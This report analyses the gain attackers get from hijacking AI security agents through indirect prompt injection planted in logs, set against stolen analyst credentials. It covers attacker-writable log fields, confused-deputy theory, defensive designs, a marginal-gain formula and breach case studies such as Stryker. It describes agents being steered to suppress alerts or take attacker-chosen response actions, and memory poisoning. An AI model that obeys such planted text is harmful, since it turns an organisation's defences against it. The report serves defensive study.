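# What attackers gain from hijacking a defensive AI agent compared with stolen analyst credentials

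## Security agents and the ways an intruder can borrow their authority

A security agent is a language model with tools that investigates alerts about possible cyber attacks and may recommend or carry out a response. Some organisations let these agents isolate machines from the network, disable user accounts or change firewall rules. The agent reads records of what attackers did, so an attacker can give it text to read. If that text steers the agent, the attacker can use the powers the organisation gave it. Intruders can also gain these powers by older methods, chiefly stealing an analyst's login, so the value of hijacking an agent depends on what it adds to those methods.

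### The security operations centre and its tools

Large organisations usually have a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that detect and respond to attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide for people who run SOCs from the research non-profit MITRE, says that most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process or act on. Much of a SOC's equipment exists to cope with that volume.

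The central store is the SIEM (security information and event management), a system that collects logs and alerts from many sources so that staff can search them together. A log is a program's record of events such as sign-ins, page requests and errors. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM compares logs with a baseline of normal activity, applies rules and filters, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. Poorly chosen rules produce many false positives (alerts raised when there is no attack), and overloaded staff may then miss real attacks.

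Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each machine that reports suspicious activity and lets defenders act on the machine remotely. In a memorandum on federal agencies' defences, the White House (2021) described EDR as combining continuous monitoring and data collection with rules-based automated response and analysis.

Staff control EDR from a management console, a central interface that covers all the organisation's machines. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the documentation for its Defender for Endpoint product, describes what an analyst can do from a device's page. The analyst can run an antivirus scan, block every program that lacks a Microsoft-issued signature, or cut the machine off from the network. The analyst can also open a remote shell, a command line on the distant machine, and run scripts there. Response actions are changes meant to contain an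 attack, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account or blocking an address. Some affect more than their names suggest. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software, for example, blocks network traffic to every virtual machine on that server.

Automated response is older than language models. Many SOCs use SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which follow predefined playbooks to quarantine a system, block traffic or revoke credentials. These actions can do harm even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate legitimate users or systems.

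### One alert through a security agent

Google's Triage and Investigation Agent is a commercial example, and Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes its steps. Suppose a SIEM rule fires because an unfamiliar program has started on an employee's laptop. By default, the agent waits five minutes for late records to arrive. It then reads the alert's details and ends the investigation if the alert looks low-risk.

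Otherwise it gathers evidence. It looks up file fingerprints, network addresses and domain names in Google's threat intelligence, and checks when the organisation's systems first and last saw them. It searches for related network traffic and works out which program started which. It also interprets command lines, the text instructions that launch programs. Depending on what it finds, it plans and runs further searches. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The agent then gives a verdict of true or false positive, with a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps.

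A customer can connect that verdict to a response. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows how to add the agent as a step in a playbook. In Google's example, the playbook responds to a true positive with remediation, such as isolating the machine or blocking the user. It closes the alert for a high-confidence false positive and sends a less certain one to an analyst. The customer chooses whether the agent's step runs automatically or waits for a person to start it.

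In this arrangement the playbook turns the model's verdict into an action, so the model never has to issue a command. An intruder who can change the verdict can change what happens next, but only among the branches that the customer has built. An agent with direct access to response tools would give the intruder more options. Products differ in how much they permit. The Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) guidance on using AI for cyber defence recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Google likewise says that analysts stay in control of "critical, high-impact actions", as reported in TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

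### Why logs contain attackers' words

When a browser requests a page from a web server, it sends the web address and a short line identifying the browser, both of which the sender controls. A person trying to log in can also enter any username, even one that doesn't exist. Programs commonly record these values as they arrive, especially when something goes wrong, because an engineer investigating a fault needs to see the input that caused it.

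In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues measured how readily an outsider can plant text in the records an agent reads. They studied IT operations agents, which diagnose faults rather than attacks but read much the same records as security agents. Their tool sent 120 requests to a test application that imitates a social network, leaving 29 records that contained text the researchers had chosen. One was a web server error that repeated the requested path, and another was an application record that repeated the name of a nonexistent user. Some fields are much less useful for planting text, since a field for a network address will hold only a network address.

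*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) adds domain-name lookups, email headers and submitted form contents to the list of security-log fields that an attacker can write. The paper notes that a single request can carry both the attack and the planted text. The attacker needs no separate way to deliver the text, because the SOC deliberately collects evidence of attacks.

In traditional log injection, an attacker forges or truncates log entries to mislead investigators, and strict formatting rules are a defence. Text aimed at a language model can pass a format check because it can sit inside a correctly formatted field. A conventional program treats anything in a username field as a username, but a language model reading the record receives its instructions and the evidence as plain text in the same context and has to distinguish between them.

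Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants text in data that a model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted guidance. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the model through its normal interface. The text does not have to look like an order. Pasquini and colleagues planted false explanations of a fault together with a harmful remedy, which an agent could adopt as a legitimate fix.

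The weakness is widespread and affects more than one developer's models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The contest covered coding, computer-use and general tool-using agents, so its results don't show how often attacks would succeed against agents in a SOC.

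For security agents, it is more useful to treat "indirect prompt injection" as the method and "agent hijacking" as the result, although CAISI treats the terms as synonyms. In an injection, the intruder plants text that the model reads. The agent is hijacked if it then uses its own permissions for the intruder's purpose, without the intruder taking over its account. If the agent reads the planted text but ignores it, there has been an injection but no hijacking.

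An intruder may also want something other than a response action. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations and agents that cannot reach any conclusion, alongside tool calls that the attacker directs. Suppressing an alert can help an intruder even when the agent has no power to change anything.

### Three starting positions

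The value of hijacking a defensive AI agent depends on the access the intruder already has. Most cases involve one of three intruders: an outsider who can only trigger log entries, someone who controls one machine, or someone who holds a stolen account.

The outsider has no login and no machine inside the organisation. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker of this kind, who can send traffic to public services but cannot alter the logs after collection. Their attacker knows that a language model reads the logs somewhere, and does not know what instructions it has. Before such a person can misuse a response action, a series of conditions has to hold:

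- The organisation runs a service that the outsider can reach, and the service logs a field that the outsider controls.
- The text survives storage in a usable form. Real logging systems shorten and rewrite values.
- An agent starts work and retrieves that particular record.
- The model accepts the text as guidance.
- The agent has permission to act, or a playbook or a person acts on its conclusion.

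An outsider may be able to start the agent. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents begin work in response to an alert or a user's ticket, or on a schedule. An outsider can often trigger an alert by causing errors, but if the agent runs on a schedule, the outsider can only leave the text and wait. Even when every condition holds, the agent's action must be useful to someone who has no foothold. Isolating a server disrupts the business but doesn't give the outsider access. A false repair that weakens a public service could let the outsider in afterwards, which was the attacker's goal in Pasquini and colleagues' study.

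An intruder who controls one machine, perhaps through malware on a laptop, faces fewer obstacles because they can run programs there and choose the file names and command lines that EDR reports to a security agent. Pasquini and colleagues contrast their outsider with the attackers in two earlier studies of automated network defence, who already had a privileged position inside the target. In one of those studies, the attackers could create or modify logs and alerts at will.

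But controlling a machine does not give an intruder control of the console. In Microsoft's product, a user can isolate a device only with access to its device group and a role that permits active remediation. Malicious software on an ordinary employee's laptop gives the intruder neither. To use the defenders' tools against another machine, the intruder must steal a suitable login or session, find a flaw in the console, or hijack an agent that already has the permission. An intruder who tries to hijack an agent must still get past the model's judgement and the agent's limits, just as an outsider would. The intruder can still do a good deal without an agent, such as copying the laptop's files or attacking neighbouring machines directly.

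When Defender for Endpoint isolates a device, the device loses its network connections but keeps its link to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. Records from the device can therefore still reach the SOC, and any agent there, after the intruder has lost ordinary access to the device.

The third intruder has stolen a security analyst's or administrator's login, session or access key. The effort goes into obtaining it and getting past any sign-in checks. After that, the account's role determines what the intruder can do. An account that can only view alerts provides information but no response actions. With the right role and device group, the intruder can open a device's page, select an action, type a comment and confirm. The intruder chooses the target and the timing, without having to deceive a model. If the account also has the right to open a remote shell, the intruder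 can run scripts on the organisation's machines, which allows far more than isolating or blocking them.

These positions can overlap. A person with a stolen account can also plant text in logs, and an outsider who succeeds may soon control a machine. What an intruder gains by hijacking the agent therefore depends on what that intruder could already do.

### Hijacking an agent and stealing its key

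An agent needs its own credentials, usually a key or token, which is a secret string that proves its identity to other systems. An intruder who steals this string doesn't need to influence the model. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists the response actions that software can request through Defender for Endpoint. They include isolating a machine, releasing it from isolation, running commands on it remotely, and "offboarding" it, which removes it from the EDR service. Anyone with a key that has the necessary permissions can request these actions from their own program.

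In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries distinguish misusing a trusted agent from stealing its keys. They describe the misuse as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Keys are easier to steal when an organisation leaves them unchanged for long periods, shares them between agents or protects them poorly. A thief who has them can carry out sensitive operations "while bypassing behavioural guardrails". A hijacked agent is still constrained by its instructions, refusal training, filters and playbook, however imperfectly these hold, whereas a thief with its key is limited only by the key's permissions. For this comparison, the thief therefore holds a stolen account, and it matters little that the account belonged to an AI product.

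Two incidents show how easily news coverage can blur the difference between hijacked agents and stolen credentials. In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, to take data from customers' Salesforce systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the campaign might have affected. In March 2026, according to a timeline by the security company Trend Micro, an attacker used a token taken from the AI company Context.ai to enter the Google account of an employee at the web-hosting company Vercel, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Both incidents involved AI products, but neither product was a security agent, and the attackers got in with stolen tokens rather than planted text, so neither case is evidence about hijacking.

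The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with excessive permissions. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then sends crafted requests that lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments. This case is less clear-cut because the attacker has broken into a tool, but it is still hijacking because the agent makes the changes under its own identity.

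Stolen credentials and hijacked agents also need different remedies. When Salesloft first disclosed a problem with Drift, it urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cancelling a stolen token shuts out a thief who relies on it, but it would not stop a hijacked agent, which would receive the new token and go on reading the same logs.

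## When a confused agent adds to what an intruder already has

A hijacked security agent is an example of the confused deputy, a problem programmers knew about decades before language models. The older cases show why the problem is hard to fix, but not whether an intruder gains anything from it.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to its home directory, where it kept a file of statistics on its own use.

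The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler could have refused every file name in its home directory, but some customers might have had good reason to write there. A list of forbidden files would have needed a new entry whenever another sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when the compiler gained its extra permission. From then on, the compiler held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

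This kind of permission is called ambient authority. A program with ambient authority names only an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the program's identity or role. The request does not show whose purpose it serves. When a security agent asks a management console to isolate a machine, the console likewise checks the agent's role. The request looks the same whether the agent relied on sound evidence or on text that an intruder typed into a username field.

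Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities for each file. But some applications needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer has to give the compiler one for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file doesn't have one for that file.

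Neither remedy carries over easily to a security agent. Someone who plants text in a log hands over no reference, because the agent picks the target itself from what it has read. To choose the right authority for each action, the agent would have to know which input prompted that action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an ideal function that traces an action back to the instructions behind it, and does not assume that real agents can perform it perfectly. Under this framework, the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. For example, isolating a server is the right response to an infection, but it is a hijacking if an intruder's text prompted it.

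### Whether narrower permissions solve the problem

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. Filters and training can make an attack harder, but David C thinks developers may never eliminate the risk, and suggests that language models may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

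Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose an ideal observer examines a model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted source, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap therefore leaves some error. Overlap is certain at the model's input, where a common word has the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. Their result rules out only a guarantee that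 the model will never be fooled, so it is consistent with a model that an attacker could fool once in a million attempts.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reach a similar limit with a different argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They consider two situations that look identical to an agent, one where an action is appropriate and one where an attacker has faked the evidence for it. The agent must act with the same probability in both, so any policy that blocks more attacks also blocks more legitimate actions. The argument applies only where the agent cannot check the evidence. For example, if odd behaviour is logged as planned maintenance, an agent with access to a reliable maintenance calendar can check whether maintenance was planned.

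An organisation can accept that the model can be confused and give it less authority to misuse. Pant and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it excludes any system in which a separate program, outside the model, decides which actions to allow. David C likewise recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model. The disagreement is over how much authority an organisation can take away before the agent stops being useful.

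One extreme is to make the agent read-only. *LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that debug cloud systems, notes that an intruder cannot use such an agent to gain privileges or run code, whatever text it reads. A read-only security agent could still wrongly dismiss an alert. David C relays a more flexible rule, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If a SOC applied this rule strictly, an agent that read a log line from an anonymous web visitor could then take no response actions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that reads attackers' log entries and isolates machines has all three.

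Other designs let the agent act within limits. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the model picks an action from a short list, such as blocking an address, killing a process or disabling a user, and supplies a target. Ordinary software checks the target's format and fills in a prepared command. Because the model never writes the command, an intruder can't use it to insert their own. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of action and target remains open to attack. A business partner's real address will pass a format check, so the agent could still block it, and disabling the wrong administrator's account can do serious harm even though the action is on the list.

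A stricter check would test whether the agent may take this action against this target. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three public toolkits for building agents. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but none checked the values in each call by default. Mellafe Zuvic wrote a separate program that compares each call with rules set by the operator. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, as well as 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that had access to the reasons its earlier calls had failed.

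Those tests centred on payments, where an operator can list the few accounts that should receive money. The right targets for a response action are harder to list in advance, because the agent's job is to find out which machine has a problem. An organisation can still exclude its most important servers and administrators from automatic action. This limits the damage from a hijacking, but the intruder can still choose targets among the ordinary machines.

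### The airtight hatchway test

David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. An intruder with a stolen account may already have equivalent access.

Raymond Chen, a programmer at Microsoft, has written a series of blog posts about reported security flaws that give an attacker nothing, because exploiting them requires the privileges they yield. *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006) argues that a bug is a security hole only if it lets someone do something they otherwise could not. Suppose a program has a fault that makes it run code hidden in a very long file name. A person at the keyboard could spend hours crafting such a name, but they could already run the same code by putting it in a program of their own.

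Chen applies the test to other reports in later posts under the same title. Chen (2023) considers a report of an attack that required editing a user's configuration file, which only that user or an administrator could do. Chen asks who the attacker is, who the victim is and what the attacker has gained. In a July 2026 post, Chen dismisses a report that an attacker could switch off security features by changing certain settings, because only an administrator can change them. Chen compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

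After Chen rejected one person's report, that person replied that administrator rights are trivial to obtain. Chen's *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side* explains that the exploit still requires administrator rights and grants nothing beyond them. However easily an intruder becomes an administrator, the power comes from doing so, and the exploit adds none.

A sceptic can apply the same reasoning to security agents. If an intruder has an analyst's account that can isolate any machine, using that account is faster than persuading an agent to isolate one.

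Hijacking does matter in some cases under this test. Chen names two in the 2006 post: injecting code into a program that runs with higher privileges than the attacker's, and attacking over the internet with no initial access. An agent with response permissions resembles the more privileged program, and an outsider who plants text in a web server's log resembles the internet attacker.

An intruder who controls one machine is an intermediate case. Chen (2024) discusses a reported attack that would turn control of one computer into control of a domain, a group of computers under common administration. Chen accepts that control of one computer does not extend to the others, so an agent that acts on a second machine would give this intruder something new. But the reported attack worked only if a domain administrator signed in to the compromised computer, and the intruder could then record the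 administrator's password instead. If an administrator does sign in, the intruder may therefore have an easier way to reach the second machine than through the agent.

### The marginal gain from one action

Chen's test gives a yes or no answer, whereas an intruder usually has some chance of success by each route and some risk of discovery. For a single response action, the marginal gain from hijacking can be written as

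G = v × p × (1 − q) − c

- v is what the action is worth to the intruder.
- p is the chance that hijacking produces the action.
- q is the chance that the intruder achieves it by means they already hold.
- c is the cost of the extra exposure that hijacking brings, in the same units as v.

The formula compares using existing means alone with also trying the hijacking. Existing means succeed with probability q, and the hijacking succeeds with probability p. If the two are independent, at least one succeeds with probability q + p(1 − q). Hijacking therefore adds p(1 − q), the chance that it works and the existing means fail. Multiplying this by v and subtracting c gives G.

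The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. They set v at 10 and c at 0.5 throughout.

| Intruder | q | G when p = 0.1 | G when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Holder of one machine | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Holder of a stolen account | 0.95 | −0.45 | −0.25 |

Making the agent five times easier to hijack greatly increases the gain for the outsider and the holder of one machine. With these figures, the holder of the stolen account still loses by trying, and would only break even if the hijacking were certain to work, since 10 × 1 × 0.05 equals the exposure cost of 0.5. The outsider breaks even when the chance of success, p, is 0.05, and the holder of one machine when it is about 0.083. Real values of p vary with the model and the experiment.

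The table uses the same value of the action for everyone, which overstates its value to an outsider with little use for an isolated server. If v falls to 2 for that outsider and p stays at 0.1, G becomes −0.3.

The formula also makes a strong assumption that the two routes succeed or fail independently. If the organisation has excluded a server from remote isolation, the stolen account and the agent will both fail to isolate it. Hijacking adds less than the formula gives when the routes tend to succeed and fail together like this, and more when the agent tends to succeed where the account fails. A failed hijacking might also alert the defenders, who could then disable the stolen account. The intruder would lose a route that had been likely to work, and c has to include that loss.

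### When a stolen account is not enough

Setting q to 0.95 assumes that the account can perform the action. An account limited to viewing alerts, or to the machines of one office, may not be able to. If the agent has the missing permission and the intruder has no other route, q is 0 for that action. An intruder with that account then gains as much as the outsider in the table, 0.5 or 4.5 depending on p. The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each action, because an intruder may need the agent for only one task in ten.

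The other exception is when the agent attracts less attention than the stolen account. An intruder who uses the account risks discovery too, so might use the agent instead. If d is the loss from exposure when using the account directly, direct use is worth vq − d and hijacking alone is worth vp − c. The agent is the better choice only if d − c, the reduction in that loss, is greater than v(q − p).

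With the invented figures and p = 0.5, the saving would have to exceed 4.5, almost half the action's value. If p were 0.9, a saving of just over 0.5 would be enough. A quiet route is therefore little use to this intruder unless it is also fairly reliable. The saving in exposure depends on whether defenders treat the agent's actions as routine, which only monitoring evidence can establish.

### Points of comparison

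The formula reduces each route to a few numbers. Estimating those numbers requires comparing the routes on entry requirements, reach, precision of control, feedback, persistence and traces left.

The entry requirement is what the intruder needs before starting. Hijacking an agent can require as little as getting text into a log the agent will read, whereas using an analyst's account requires stealing the credentials first. G excludes this effort because its definition assumes the intruder's existing access. An attacker who has not yet broken in and is deciding which route to try would have to count it.

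An intruder's reach is the set of machines and accounts they can affect. The agent's permissions limit that reach if the intruder hijacks the agent, and the account's role limits it if they steal an analyst's credentials. Which reach is wider depends on the organisation, so you can't tell from the product names alone.

A person at a console chooses both the action and the target, while a hijacked agent may choose a different action or target from the one the intruder wants. When Koutidis and colleagues fed their system 54 alerts from three staged attacks, the model proposed 41 actions. For a password-guessing attack, it proposed blocking the correct address 36 times. For the misuse of a valid account, it proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account. Its one proposal to kill a process took the target from the wrong field. The system held every action for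 human approval and carried out none. The model made these mistakes on its own, but an intruder trying to produce one particular action would face the same unreliability.

An intruder can use feedback to learn whether an attempt worked and how to improve the next one. Someone with a console account can see the result of an action, while an outsider may see only that a service has stopped responding. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant in 150 scenarios, using a second model as the attacker. The attacking model had the assistant's instructions and could revise its message up to 15 times in each of three separate runs. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for fixed messages. Its first message worked in 61.4% of cases, so much of the increase came before any feedback. The best messages also worked unchanged against three other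 models in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases. An intruder might therefore be able to practise on a different model and need less feedback from the target.

Persistence is how long the access lasts. A stolen account works until the defenders disable it or the session expires. A hijacking usually affects one investigation, although other investigations may retrieve the same record. It can last longer if the agent keeps memory between tasks. Siu and colleagues describe memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that affects an agent's later sessions.

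An intruder using a stolen account can leave sign-ins and console actions under an employee's name. A hijacking leaves actions under the agent's name, and the planted text usually remains in the logs that the SOC collects. Koutidis and colleagues store every command with the model's stated reasons and the result, which would let an investigator trace a strange action to the record that prompted it. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, but an attacker who rehearsed on another system would avoid leaving those failures in the target's logs.

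## What incident reports show about stolen accounts and compromised machines

The value of a hijacked agent depends heavily on q, the chance that an intruder can do the same thing with access they already have. Incident reports aren't enough to estimate q, because companies and journalists mostly write about intrusions that caused damage and rarely about attempts that fail at the login page. But the reports show what intruders have done with stolen accounts and compromised machines, without hijacking a security agent.

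### Stryker, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased devices across Stryker, an American maker of medical and surgical equipment with 56,000 employees. Stryker managed its laptops and phones with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service. From a single web console, Intune administrators can enforce security settings, run scripts or remotely erase any enrolled device, such as a lost laptop.

According to Krebs on Security (2026), an anonymous source with knowledge of the attack on Stryker said the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send a remote wipe command to all connected devices. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account, which has very broad powers over an organisation's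 Microsoft systems. According to that source, they then wiped almost 80,000 devices. The security company SOCRadar, citing the same BleepingComputer report, says the wiping took place between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, an average of more than 400 devices a minute. SOCRadar also notes that Stryker has not publicly confirmed the full sequence of events.

The attackers claimed a much higher figure of more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices erased. The security company Palo Alto Networks links the group, Handala, to Iran's intelligence ministry. Some of Handala's other claims look doubtful. It said it had shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, although Stryker's website listed employees in only 61. It also said it had taken 50 terabytes of data, but TechRadar reports that investigators found no evidence of any theft. The lower figure of 80,000 devices works out to about 1.4 per employee,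 compared with about 3.6 for 200,000. It is easier to believe, but it rests on one anonymous source. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) contains no device count.

Stryker revised its description of the attack as the investigation went on. On 12 March the company said it had detected no malware and the attack had affected only its internal Microsoft systems. On 23 March it said investigators had found a malicious file, which the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other machines. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, attributes the incident to that file but also says the attackers wiped the devices by abusing Intune. The early descriptions of an attack without malware were therefore wrong, although the wiping apparently needed only a console and an account.

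The damage extended to personal phones that some employees had enrolled for work. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes online posts from people who appeared to be employees. One wrote that they could no longer log in to many accounts because their wiped phone had supplied the login codes. Krebs on Security cites news reports that Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. Stryker said that shipping delays had forced some operations that needed personalised implants to be rescheduled.

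Stryker's production stopped for almost three weeks, according to MarketBeat's *Stryker Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, and its adjusted earnings per share for the first quarter fell by 8.5%. The company was fully operational again by 9 April. In a regulatory filing that day, which MassDevice summarises, Stryker said that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results but probably not on its full-year forecast. Second-quarter sales rose by 9.4%, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Stryker’s net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B*. If the reports are right, the attackers used a single administrator's account to halt a multinational manufacturer for weeks, but did it no lasting financial harm.

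How the attackers got the account is uncertain. SecurityWeek's *Iranian Hackers Likely Used Malware-Stolen Credentials in Stryker Breach* reports a theory from Alon Gal of the threat intelligence company Hudson Rock that they used credentials stolen by infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy saved passwords and similar secrets from infected computers. Gal found credentials for Stryker administrators in collections of infostealer data. Most of the credentials were months or years old, so he concluded that Stryker had had ample time to reset them and avoid the breach. His conclusion depends on the attackers having used those credentials, and finding a password in a stolen collection doesn't prove that anyone logged in with it.

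Hijacking a security agent would have added nothing to the wipe for an intruder with this account. The intruder could already act on every enrolled device and choose what to do and when. A stealthier method would also have had little value, since thousands of employees notice when their devices go blank. An outsider who hijacked an agent with permission only to isolate machines could not have done the same harm, because isolation leaves the data in place and defenders can reverse it.

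### Requiring a second administrator's approval

A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cyber security agency, urged organisations to tighten control of Intune and similar products. It recommended giving each administrative role only the permissions it needs, requiring phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (a login check beyond the password), and having a second administrator approve sensitive actions such as wiping a device. CISA did not say which of these controls Stryker had lacked.

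The last recommendation refers to an Intune feature called Multi Admin Approval. An organisation has to set it up, and Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the process:

1. An administrator creates an access policy that names a type of change, such as device actions, and a group of people who can approve it. A second administrator must approve the policy before it takes effect.
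2. When an administrator later tries to wipe a device, Intune holds the request and records the reason given for it.
3. A different administrator, who belongs to the approval group, accepts or rejects the request.
4. If the answer is yes, the first administrator returns and completes the action. A request that nobody takes further expires after three days.

Nobody, including Global Administrators, can approve their own request. If Stryker had used such a policy for device wipes, an attacker with only one stolen account could not have wiped any devices.

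However, the reported attackers had two accounts, since they had used the first to create another. The second account could give approval only if it belonged to the group that the policy names. A Global Administrator has broad powers, so the protection depends on who can change that group's membership. The organisation also has to protect the policy, since an intruder who could delete it would no longer need approval. Microsoft lets a company require a second approval for changes to access policies and administrative roles.

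The other controls would work at different points in the attack. In guidance that CISA's alert draws on, Microsoft (2026) advises companies to limit an administrator to the devices of one region or business unit, so that someone who stole the account could wipe only those devices. Microsoft also recommends granting powerful roles for a limited time, so the account may have no special permissions when a thief logs in with an old password. Phishing-resistant authentication could stop the thief from logging in.

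Requiring a second approval slows legitimate work. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* lists delay among the risks, along with putting the wrong accounts in the approval group. Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so an administrator with an urgent request has to contact an approver directly. Microsoft advises companies to prepare an emergency procedure with a review afterwards. An intruder might then try to invoke that procedure.

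Approval also applies to requests that software sends to Intune. According to Recast Software's *Intune Multi Admin Approval now enforced on Graph API calls*, a company can exempt a particular application if a second administrator agrees. Human administrators still need approval for the same action. If a company exempted the application identity its security agent uses, the agent could wipe a device without approval, but someone using a stolen administrator's account could not. Someone who already held an administrator's account would then gain from hijacking the agent. A thief with the application's own key would have the same exemption.

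### Intruders inside security consoles

The Stryker attackers used Intune, a device management product, to destroy data. In two older cases, intruders reached the consoles of security products, which are closer than Intune to the tools that security agents use.

In 2023 the criminal group BlackCat attacked a customer of the security company Sophos. TechRadar's *Azure cloud storage hacked with stolen Microsoft accounts* reports that the attackers stole a one-time password, a short-lived login code, from the victim's LastPass password manager. They used it to enter Sophos Central, the console the customer used to manage its Sophos products. There they changed security policies and turned off Tamper Protection, which stops people and programs from disabling the security software. They then encrypted the customer's systems and 39 cloud storage accounts.

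The attackers seem to have controlled a machine before they had access to the console, since Cybersecurity Help says they used remote management tools and the Chrome browser to open the password manager. They used that machine to get the login they needed to weaken security on others. Raymond Chen described this kind of shortcut in the case of a domain administrator's password. Hijacking an agent with permission to change security policies would have given these attackers a second way to weaken security, which they managed to do without one.

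The attackers did some of the damage without using Sophos Central. They entered the victim's Azure cloud storage with a separate stolen key, which they had built into their ransomware. Better protection of the console might therefore have saved some of the victim's systems, but not the storage accounts. Keeping login codes outside the password manager would have made the console harder to enter, and a rule like Intune's second approval could have stopped one account from switching off protection.

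In 2024, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described another case, in which members of the group UNC3944, also known as Scattered Spider, telephoned company help desks and posed as employees. They often knew the employee's date of birth, manager and last four Social Security digits, which was enough to pass the help desk's first checks. Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* quotes Mandiant as finding "unauthorized access" to applications including CrowdStrike, a major EDR vendor, CyberArk, which protects privileged accounts, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

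This shows that intruders have used stolen credentials to get into a security vendor's product at victim organisations. It is weaker evidence about response actions, because the quoted finding doesn't specify what the intruders' role in CrowdStrike allowed or whether they isolated any machines. The damage Dark Reading describes is mostly data theft. The intruders used ordinary synchronisation services to copy files from cloud applications to storage elsewhere. They also created virtual machines inside victims' networks and removed the default Microsoft Defender protections from those machines so that they could work with less monitoring.

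Mandiant's findings also suggest that intruders can sometimes extend a stolen account's access. Techzine reports that UNC3944 misused permissions in Okta, a login service, to assign compromised accounts to more applications. An account that could not open the security console when it was stolen might therefore be able to open it hours later. For such an intruder, a missing permission does not always make q zero.

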